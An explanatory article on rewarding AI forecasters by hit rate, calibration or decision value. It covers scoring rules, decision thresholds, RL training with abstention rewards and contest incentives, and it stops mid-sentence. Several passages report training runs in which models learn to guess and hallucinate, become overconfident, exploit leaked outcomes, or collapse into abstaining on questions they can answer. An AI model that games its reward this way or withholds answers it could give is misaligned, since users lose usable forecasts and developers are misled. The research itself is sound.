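# Rewarding AI forecasters for hit rate, for honest probabilities, or for the value of decisions

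## Forecasts, decisions and training rewards

AI forecasting is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly large language models, to estimate how likely future events are, such as whether a river will flood tomorrow or whether a bill will pass this year. Developers train many of these systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more common. Developers can choose to reward the model for naming the outcome that happened, for stating honest probabilities, for winning bets, or for improving the decisions people make with the forecast. These goals overlap less than one might expect, and a model that does very well on one can be worse than no model at all on another.

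A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a precisely worded question. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write it as π̂ = P̂(Z = 1 | I_t), where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and I_t is the information available before time t. The forecaster commits to a number at time t, which must be before the question resolves (its answer is settled). The question must also include a rule for settling it. For example, "flood" might mean that the gauge at a certain bridge passes four metres.

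A yes-or-no prediction records only whether the forecaster's probability is above or below 50%. Before the US Senate election in Iowa in November 2026, the forecasters of Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning, while prices on the betting market Polymarket implied 43%. Turek won, so as yes-or-no predictions the first was right and the second wrong, although both were close to 50%. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) uses the Brier score, which gives similar probabilities similar scores. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. For Iowa, Good Judgment's score is 0.23 and Polymarket's is 0.32.

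### Hit rate, calibration and discrimination

The hit rate, also called accuracy, is the share of forecasts whose favoured outcome happened. It is easy to explain but can be nearly meaningless for rare events. In the 1880s the US Army forecaster John Finley issued 2,803 tornado forecasts, 100 of which called for a tornado. He put his accuracy between 95.6% and 98.6%. According to NOAA's *Our Stories*, a history from the US weather agency, he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had forecast "no tornado" every time.

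Yet Finley's forecasts contained information that a constant forecast of "no tornado" lacks. They showed discrimination, meaning that they partly separated the cases in which a tornado came from those in which none did. One measure of this is the share of tornado cases for which he had forecast a tornado, minus the share of quiet cases for which he had forecast one. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, gives a result of 52%. Giving the same forecast every day scores zero on this measure.

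Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Checking it requires many forecasts, because one outcome is not enough to establish that 70% was wrong. Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the forecasts into bins, measure the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin.

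Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated and have the same hit rate even though one is much more useful. In a town on a river, the chance of a flood is 5% on half of all days and 35% on the other half, and the morning's evidence reveals which kind of day it is. The base rate, the overall frequency of floods, is therefore 20%. A forecaster who states 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A forecaster who states 5% and 35% on the appropriate days is just as well calibrated and can also tell the days apart. Both consider "no flood" more likely every day, so both have a hit rate of 80%.

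Suppose a forecaster sorts the days correctly but states 1% and 90%. It is overconfident, meaning that its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence supports. The gaps are 4 points on half the days and 55 on the rest, for an ECE of 29.5 points, while discrimination is as good as before. Elkan (2001) observes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of statistical model, usually give probabilities that are too extreme but tend to rank cases in the right order.

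The opposite fault is hedging, where a forecaster reports a number closer to the middle or the base rate than it believes, or declines to answer when its belief would support an answer. For example, a forecaster is hedging if it believes the probabilities in two cases are 5% and 35% but reports 12% and 28%. Reporting 35% because the evidence supports it isn't hedging, even if the town finds that number unsatisfying.

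### From a probability to a decision

Meteorologists have held for decades that a forecast's value depends on what people do with it. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) begins with a remark by Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, that forecasts have no value in themselves and gain it only by influencing decisions.

Suppose someone must choose whether to act before an event that has probability p. If they act and the event does not come, they have wasted some amount compared with doing nothing. Call that cFP, the cost of a false positive. If they do not act and the event comes, they lose more than they would have lost by acting. Call the difference cFN, the cost of a false negative. Acting risks cFP with probability 1 − p, and not acting risks cFN with probability p. So acting has the lower expected cost when

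(1 − p) × cFP < p × cFN,

which rearranges to

p > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. When the costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5, the value built into any yes-or-no prediction. Elkan points out that learning methods that maximise accuracy also implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. They suit a user for whom a false alarm and a missed event are equally bad.

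Few users are in that position, and the same user may need a different threshold from one case to the next. Elkan's example is a bank that must approve or refuse credit card purchases. If the bank refuses a genuine purchase, it forgoes a 2% gain on the sale and annoys the customer, which Elkan values at a $20 loss. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs the full amount, whereas refusing it brings a benefit worth $20. For a $1,000 purchase, these figures give a cFP of 40 and a cFN of 1,020, so the bank should refuse once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, even though the purchase is very probably genuine. For a $10 purchase, the threshold is about 40%. The bank therefore needs the probability of fraud, because it can't decide whether to approve the $1,000 purchase from a verdict of "probably genuine".

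Estimating the costs can be contentious. In 1887 General William B. Hazen ended tornado forecasting because, according to NOAA's history, he believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. In the terms used here, he assigned a very high value to cFP.

In the river town, full protection for a day costs 1, whether or not the water rises, and an unprotected flood costs 10. Protecting on a dry day wastes 1, so cFP is 1. On a flood day, failing to protect costs 10 where protecting would have cost 1, so cFN is 9. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. An easy mistake is to enter 10 for cFN, which gives 1/11. Elkan warns against this kind of error and insists on measuring every cost from the same baseline. Palmer and Richardson reach the correct threshold with a shorter rule, which is to act if p exceeds C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss. This rule works whenever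 protection prevents the whole loss.

With a threshold of 0.10, the town should protect on the 35% days but not on the 5% days. The table compares this policy with the alternatives. The third column gives the average daily decision loss, which is the cost to a user of acting on a forecast, given what then happened. The last column gives Palmer and Richardson's measure of value, which is 0 for the best a user could do knowing only the base rate and 1 for perfect foresight.

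| Policy | Days called correctly | Average daily cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict "no flood" every day, never protect | 80% | 2.00 | −1.25 |
| Raise the alarm and protect on the 35% days | 65% | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Protect every day | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Protect only when a flood is really coming | 100% | 0.20 | 1 |

Without protection, the town loses 10 on each flood day, and floods come on 20% of days, so the average loss is 2.00 a day. With the alarm, the town pays 1 on each day with a 35% chance of flooding and loses an expected 0.50 on each day with a 5% chance, which averages 0.75 a day. The alarm is wrong on 65% of the days it sounds, which lowers the hit rate from 80% to 65%. Anyone choosing between these forecasters by hit rate would pick the one that costs the town more than two and a half times as much.

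The distortions described earlier can raise a town's costs. If the forecaster hedges and reports 12% and 28%, both numbers lie above the threshold, so the town protects every day and its daily cost rises from 0.75 to 1.00. The overconfident forecaster who reports 1% and 90% does this town no harm, because both numbers fall on the correct side of 0.10. In a neighbouring town, protection costs 5, so the threshold is 0.5. That town should never protect, at a cost of 2.00 a day. If it trusts the 90% forecast, it protects on half of all days and pays 2.75 a day. A miscalibrated probability harms users when it falls on the wrong side of their threshold, and a forecaster who serves many users cannot know all their thresholds in advance.

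Palmer and Richardson show something similar in real forecasts. They compared two products of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in 24 hours, across Europe in the summer of 2014. One was a single high-resolution run of the weather model, which gives a yes or no. The other was an ensemble of many runs, in which the share of runs with more than 5 mm serves as the probability. The ensemble was worth more at every ratio of cost to loss. For users with very low or very high ratios, the single run was worth no more than the base rate. Part of the gap arose because the single run gives no probability. It gains value when forecasters use past errors to turn it into a distribution, though the ensemble still beats it in the medium range.

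### AI forecasters in late 2026

On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems now perform about as well as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament series called FutureEval, in which ten of its Pro forecasters, people with excellent records on the site, answer the same questions as AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points. The points derive from the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the penalty for confident error has no limit. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a 0.26-point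 gap means about 0.25% less. Individual Pros still took the top four places on the leaderboard. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding track records, has produced similar results. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, which the institute concedes is a weakness. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison for this and for the possibility that leading systems largely repeat market prices. FutureEval's Pros answer new questions each season, so the criticism about old human forecasts does not apply to its results.

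Forecasts this good are worth acting on, so any bias that training introduces will also affect the decisions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, finds that the systems are still sometimes overconfident. He suspects that working out how to use their forecasts may be harder than producing them. Decisions often depend on conditional questions, such as what happens to crime if a city cuts its police budget. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still rank them below top superforecasters on these questions.

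### Training on resolved events

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. The developers give the model a question and, usually, some dated news. The model writes out its reasoning, drawing each word at random from probabilities determined by its internal weights, so a second attempt at the same prompt may reason differently and reach a different forecast. It finishes with a forecast, say 35%. A program compares the forecast with what happened and computes one number, the reward. The developers never give the model the correct probability, which nobody knows for most real events. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that passages with rewards above a baseline become more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the baseline is the average reward over several attempts at the same question. Over thousands of rounds, the model comes to produce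 more of whatever earned high rewards.

Forecasting suits this loop because the reward needs no human grader. In mathematics and programming, a checker can verify an answer immediately. *Future-as-Label* (2026) extends the method to real-world events. It gives the model only information from before a cut-off date, then uses the event's outcome to determine the reward. If the event has already happened, training doesn't have to wait for the outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 100,000 historical true-or-false questions, 10,000 of them real and the rest synthetic, and paired questions with news articles from before the prediction date. Its best system, which pooled seven training runs, reached a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions and significantly outperformed much larger models of the time. *AlphaBet* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that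 gathers its own evidence and revisits an event at several dates, and it uses the event's eventual outcome to supervise the agent's decisions at every date.

Historical questions carry a risk of leakage, which Xu and colleagues divide into two kinds: the evidence may contain information from after the forecast date, or the model may have learned the outcome in its earlier training. In both cases, the model can earn a high reward for a near-certain forecast by using leaked information instead of forecasting, and training reinforces this.

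Even with clean data, developers still have to choose a formula that turns a yes-or-no outcome into a reward. The simplest is the correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the negative of the Brier score as an example of the most direct approach. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes. Suppose that on one of the river town's 35% days, one model states 35% and another states 1%. Both favour "no flood", so each gets a correctness reward of 1 if the day stays dry and 0 if the flood comes, an average of 0.65. The negative Brier score averages −0.23 for the model that states 35% and −0.34 for the model that states 1%. Only the 35% forecast would lead the town to put up its barriers.

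## Rewards for correct answers, abstentions and contest wins

A correctness reward pays for the likeliest answer and for nothing else. Suppose that on one of the river town's 35% days a model answers "flood" with probability x and "no flood" otherwise. Its chance of being right is

0.35x + 0.65(1 − x) = 0.65 − 0.30x.

The expected reward falls linearly as x rises, so the best choice is x = 0. A model that matched its answers to the evidence, saying "flood" 35% of the time, would earn 0.545 on average, while one that always says "no flood" earns 0.65. The same holds with more than two possible answers. The expected reward is then an average of the answers' chances of being right, weighted by how often the model gives each one, so it is highest when the model always gives the most likely answer.

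The effect on a model's probabilities depends on which part of the output the program scores. If it scores an answer that the model draws at random, training pushes the probability of the likeliest answer towards 1. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, calculate the size of this push for a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward. For a choice between two answers, it is proportional to h(1 − h) times the difference in their expected rewards, where h is the model's current probability of giving one of them. On a 35% day, the difference is 0.30 in favour of "no flood". The push weakens as the model says "flood" less often, because fewer groups contain both answers, but it never changes direction. The same happens on the 5% days. The model's probability of saying "flood" eventually falls to near zero every morning, so as a forecast it loses both its calibration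 and its discrimination between 35% days and 5% days.

A developer can instead ask for a stated probability and count it as right if it falls on the correct side of 0.5. All reports on the same side of 0.5 then earn the same reward, as with the reports of 1% and 35% compared earlier. This reward is a proper scoring rule, since no report beats the honest one, but it is not strictly proper, since many other reports do equally well. The stated number can therefore stay wherever earlier training left it. If the model's reports vary between attempts, though, the reward pushes them mildly towards the extremes. A model that averages 45% will sometimes state 52% and lose reward, and it can avoid this by moving its average further from 0.5.

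Many systems state their confidence along with an answer, such as "no flood, 99% sure". If the program that assigns the reward checks only the answer, a system that said 99% gets no extra penalty when the flood comes, so the reward doesn't discourage overconfidence. Training for correctness alone on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, has measurably damaged calibration.

### The case that grading rewards guessing

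The rewards discussed so far require the model to answer. Letting it say "I don't know" does not help if abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. Some answer always has a positive chance of being right, and therefore a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 times, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining.

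Models do guess in this way. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two causes. A model that learns from text will make mistakes about arbitrary facts that rarely appear there, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, could give partial credit, though an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer containing made-up facts.

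They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination (plausible falsehoods) will not be enough. Right-or-wrong benchmarks dominate the leaderboards, and on all of them a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. The proof is about which response scores best, so it does not establish how far a given training run will move towards guessing. The experiments below show that a run can move almost all the way.

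Guessing seems easier to defend in forecasting. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely outcome always has at least a 50% chance, so a forecaster that always answers will usually be right without making anything up. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure the forecaster was.

### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it must be before answering, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. With a target t, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

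p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p exceeds t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a target of 0.75, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses 3. A target of zero removes the penalty and restores right-or-wrong grading.

The rule applies the decision threshold to the choice between answering and staying silent. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points compared with silence, and staying silent when the answer would have been right forgoes 1 point, so the threshold formula returns t. Only the relative sizes of these two losses matter. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also states the 0.75 target as 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, which favours the same choices.

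For yes-or-no forecasts, the target has an effect only above 0.5, because the more likely outcome always has at least a 50% chance. With t = 0.9, a well-informed model in the river town forecasts "no flood" on the 5% days, when it is 95% sure, and abstains on the 35% days. An abstention therefore means that the chance of a flood is between 10% and 90%. Since the town's own threshold is 0.10, it can protect whenever the forecast is not "no flood", and it pays the same 0.75 a day as with full probabilities. With t = 0.75, "no flood" would cover every chance below 25%, and the town could not tell a safe day from one with a 20% chance. The neighbouring town, whose threshold is 0.5, would learn nothing useful from an abstention under either target. A single target sorts forecasts into only three groups, so it suits users whose thresholds fall on the boundaries between them.

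Stating the confidence target in the prompt avoids committing to one boundary between answering and abstaining. A model does the best it can at every target if it answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds the target and abstains otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and suggest auditing it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that averaging the reward over many targets turns it into a reward for a stated confidence.

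### Paying for silence in training

In *TruthRL*, the best-known test of a three-way reward, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5.

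With retrieved documents to consult, the untrained Llama model answered 48.8% of the CRAG test questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Training with the two-way reward raised correct answers to 60.3% and almost eliminated abstention, leaving 39.5% wrong. With the three-way reward, the model answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly, and abstained on 24.0%. Its share of correct answers was 3.7 points lower than with the two-way reward, but its share of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower. On a subset so hard that almost no method got anything right, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% of questions, while the two-way model answered nearly all of them wrongly.

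These abstentions were mostly well placed. On GSM8K, an easier set of grade-school maths problems, the model abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. Wei and colleagues compared this training with R-Tuning, a supervised method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it has failed in all of 256 attempts. After R-Tuning on CRAG, the model abstained on 91.3% of the maths problems, most of which it had been able to solve.

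Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, abstaining has the higher expected reward when a > p − (1 − p), so the threshold for answering is p = (1 + a)/2. The table shows their results for Llama on CRAG, to which we have added these thresholds and scores for two users. The first user considers a wrong answer as bad as a right answer is good, and the second considers it three times as bad.

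| Payment for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right − wrong | Right − 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a positive reward for abstaining encourages too much abstention. That is true on their measure, right answers minus wrong ones, which favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5. For the user who weighs errors three times as heavily as right answers, the positive reward gives the best of the three models. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 3.6, so on balance about 63% of the withheld answers would have been right. A model that has raised its threshold for answering from 0.5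 to 0.75 should withhold answers of about that accuracy. Whether these abstentions count as hedging depends on how heavily the user weighs errors.

*TIAR* (2026) objects that the +1/0/−1 reward fixes the threshold for answering at 0.5 however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on the model's success rate p on the question, from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. Abstaining then earns 1 − 2p, and answering earns 2p − 1 on average. Abstaining is still better exactly when p is below 0.5, so the change doubles the difference between the two rewards but leaves the threshold at 0.5, which is too low for a user who needs 90% reliability.

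### When silence spreads too far

Larger penalties carry a risk that calculating the expected reward for a single question does not show. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. When the model answered, it was right 70.1% of the time. At that accuracy, answering every question would earn zero on average if the penalty were 2.34.

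With a quarter of the break-even penalty, the model abstained on 1% of held-out problems in one run and 3% in another, even though some problems were too hard for it. With four times the break-even penalty, about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. That penalty corresponds to a target of 0.90, one of the values Kalai and colleagues suggest. If the model had applied the rule to each question separately, it would have kept answering the problems it had always solved. It behaved more as if it had made a single decision for the whole set, based on its average accuracy.

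Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can learn to abstain on every question. The model uses the same weights for all questions, so when training discourages an answer to a hard question, it also makes answers to easy questions slightly less likely. If answering everything loses reward on average, the hard questions have the larger effect, and the model becomes more likely to abstain on all of them. Rewards for answering easy questions should counteract this, but the model can earn them only when it still answers. In the paper's analysis, the reward gradient is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering, so it vanishes as a approaches zero.

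Developers usually also penalize the model for drifting away from its original version. Che and colleagues show that this penalty's effect on the decision to answer contains the same factor a(1 − a), so it fades too and doesn't prevent the collapse. Meanwhile, a model that abstains makes no mistakes, so the average reward climbs from a negative value towards zero, and the collapse looks like steady improvement on a developer's chart.

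They tested this on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, again with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from essentially 1 to below 0.01 in all three runs. The model was hedging on questions it could still answer, since it was right 94–97% of the time when forced to respond. In a control, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

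Che and colleagues suggest two reasons why TruthRL did not collapse in this way. Its penalty for a wrong answer was only 1, and good training data, especially with retrieved documents, may make answering score higher on average than abstaining. They built their own training mixture so that answering would score lower. They propose removing abstention from training. The model would always answer and report a confidence, trained with a proper score, and the user's threshold would then determine which answers to show.

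A model that would initially lose reward on average by answering can also improve enough during training to gain from it. In a Bottman and Oblomkov run with 1.25 times the break-even penalty, answering had a positive expected reward only if the model was right more than 75% of the time. The model started at 70% accuracy, passed 75% within 40 steps, and ended up answering 94% of held-out problems. Its few abstentions were sensible, covering 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight earlier attempts and 1% of the others.

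A forecasting model has less room to recover this way. Practice can make a model better at arithmetic, but it can't raise a 65% chance of a dry day to 95% if the weather is that uncertain. Bottman and Oblomkov ran a related comparison using logic puzzles, in which the model could take a guaranteed reward for an unproved verdict or attempt an answer that needed a certificate. One version rewarded an attempt if a checker accepted the certificate. The other rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so getting better earned nothing. They ran nine matched pairs in which attempting initially earned less than the guaranteed reward. The model kept attempting in five of the nine runs with the checker and gave up in all nine with random rewards. Where chance in the events themselves limits accuracy, a forecasting model is closer to the random case, so training may not make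 up for a penalty that the developer set too high.

### One model for many targets

A model that followed whatever target the user stated would remove the need to choose one penalty for everyone. In the first attempt to train one, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drew a new target at random for each training question, put it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty, but the model's refusal and error rates hardly changed with the target.

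*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in standard GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight attempts at a question abstain and two are wrong, subtracting the average gives each wrong answer −0.75 with a penalty of 1 and −6.75 with a penalty of 9. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both into −1.73, so the result no longer depends on the size of the penalty, which was supposed to convey the target. The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards, and groups that included correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions were rare.

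Che and colleagues found a related distortion in models that seldom answer. If the model answers in at most one attempt per group, dividing by the standard deviation makes any penalty for a wrong answer act like a penalty of 1, so the effective confidence threshold becomes 0.5. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5, intending a threshold of 0.82, would then be training the model to answer when it is only 51% sure.

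He and colleagues dropped the division. Large penalties could then have dominated training, so the team also multiplied all the rewards at a given target t by a power of (1 − t), gradually raising the exponent from 0 to 1. This scaling leaves the best choice unchanged. With Qwen3-4B, across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. When told to answer, with a target of zero, the model still got 57.4% right, against 58.2% for a model trained on correctness alone.

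The model's accuracy moved in the direction instructed but fell short of the target, reaching 81% when the target was 90%. Averaged over targets, the shortfall was zero on GSM8K but 38 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. A model with 30 billion parameters did little better on those questions, with a shortfall of 37 points. Both models scored below zero on them, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. The reward makes it worthwhile for a model to act on estimates of its own reliability, but it cannot guarantee that those estimates are accurate.

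Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reached a less encouraging result for training the answering model itself. In twelve short training runs on Qwen3-14B, they varied the size of the comparison groups, the mix of targets and whether the penalty followed the stated target, but none of these changes gave consistent gains. They then left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct, showing the answer only if the estimate exceeded the target. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, the selector raised the share of questions answered on the trivia set TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, NQ-Open, it beat the filter but still did worse than never answering. The training runs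 used only 504 questions each, so they are weak evidence against three-way rewards in general. The selector's success does suggest that estimating reliability and producing answers can be easier to learn separately.

### Prizes for finishing first

Forecasting contests can also discourage honest forecasts, even when they use a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. If only the forecaster with the best total wins a prize, the incentive is to maximise the chance of finishing first, and an honest forecast does not generally do that.

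Suppose twenty contestants all believe there is a 35% chance of a flood tomorrow, and the best Brier score wins, with ties broken by lot. If all of them report 35%, each has a 5% chance of winning. A contestant who switches to 34% wins outright if there is no flood, a 65% chance. Someone else can undercut that with 33%, and so on down to 0%. But if everyone reports 0%, a contestant who switches to 100% wins outright if there is a flood, a 35% chance. The contest settles when thirteen contestants report 0% and seven report 100%. Each then has a 5% chance of winning (0.65/13 = 0.35/7 = 0.05), and nobody can gain by switching. An honest report of 35% can't win, because someone at one of the extremes always scores better. The average of the twenty reports is still 35%, but no single report is useful to the town for planning.

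Adding more questions reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Suppose a contest covers ten independent events, each with a 70% chance, and every other contestant honestly reports 70%. A newcomer who reports 100% on every event beats them all if at least nine of the events happen, which has a probability of about 15%. In a field of a hundred, a newcomer who also reported 70% would tie with everyone else and get 1% of the prize. Yet reporting 100% gives an expected Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.21 for reporting 70%. With a hundred events, reporting 100% would almost never win, but reporting 75% would still beat the other contestants about 30% of the time.

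Lichtendahl and Winkler studied these incentives as early as 2007, in a paper on scoring rules and competition among forecasters. That paper is cited in *WOMAC* (2025), which proposes a mechanism for prediction competitions. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues warn that winner-take-all prizes can encourage forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting their beliefs, and note that such misreporting occurs in real contests. One of their examples of a rank-based reward is the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that gave its top 2% the valuable status of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference.

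Developers can create the same incentive without announcing a contest. If they train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on a small set of resolved questions, they favour versions that exaggerated and were lucky. Rewarding only the best attempt in each training group would have a similar effect. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the group average. This does not have the same effect if the algorithm leaves out the division by the standard deviation, because changing the spread of the scores then cannot raise an attempt's expected reward.

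The simplest remedy is to pay every forecaster according to a proper score, with no reference to rank. An organiser who has only one prize can award it by a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n contestants, each one's chance of winning can be

1/n + (average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)/n.

The contestants' chances of winning add up to 1 and never fall below zero. Contestants can't influence each other's scores, so they can improve their odds only by lowering their own expected Brier score, which honest reporting minimizes. If two contestants both believe an event has a 35% chance and report that honestly, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them reports 0% instead, their expected Brier score rises from 0.2275 to 0.35, and their chance of winning drops to about 44%. The drawback is that the prize sometimes goes to a poor forecaster. Splitting the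 prize into a separate small lottery for each question reduces this problem, because better forecasters will tend to win more of the money over many questions.

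## Proper scoring rules as averages over many decisions

A lottery based on Brier scores keeps contestants honest because the Brier score is strictly proper. To define this property exactly, let S(q, y) be the penalty for stating probability q when the outcome is y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes that the event has probability p expects a penalty of

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

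The score is proper if, for every p, no report gives a lower expected penalty than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q = p. The first term is the amount a false report adds to the expected Brier score. On one of the river town's 35% days, stating 1% adds 0.34², or about 0.116. An honest forecaster who mistakenly believes the chance is 1% receives the same penalty, so the score rewards a model for studying the evidence as well as for reporting its conclusion truthfully.

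The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) remarked that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century, so the dispute dates back almost to Finley's tornado forecasts.

Squaring the error is essential because if the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be p + (1 − 2p)q, a straight line in q, and the best report on a 35% day would be 0%. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, illustrates the problem with a ball drawn from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Someone who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 is off by a total of 4/3 whichever ball comes out, while someone who absurdly gives each colour a probability of zero is off by only 1. Developers still use distance.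 *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a 2026 reward that is not proper because it is based on the absolute gap between a model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy.

### The log and spherical scores

The log score, with its sign reversed to make it a penalty, is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. The expected penalty changes with q at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest only when q = p.

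The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, but they penalise the same misreport differently. On a day when the true probability is 35%, reports of 1% and 69% are both off by 34 percentage points, and each adds 0.116 to the expected Brier score. Under the log score, the report of 69% adds 0.24 and the report of 1% adds 0.97, about four times as much.

The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by √(q² + (1 − q)²), and higher is better. A geometric argument shows that it is strictly proper. The forecast can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (q, 1 − q). Dividing by the square root gives every arrow a length of 1, so only its direction matters. The expected score is proportional to how far this arrow extends along the direction of the forecaster's belief (p, 1 − p), so it is greatest when the two point the same way, which happens only when q = p.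 The spherical score lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty for a confident error is limited, as it is under the Brier score.

### What a Brier score is made of

Over many forecasts, the average Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. Murphy published the standard way to separate them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the forecasts by stated probability and find how often the event happened in each group. The average Brier score is then

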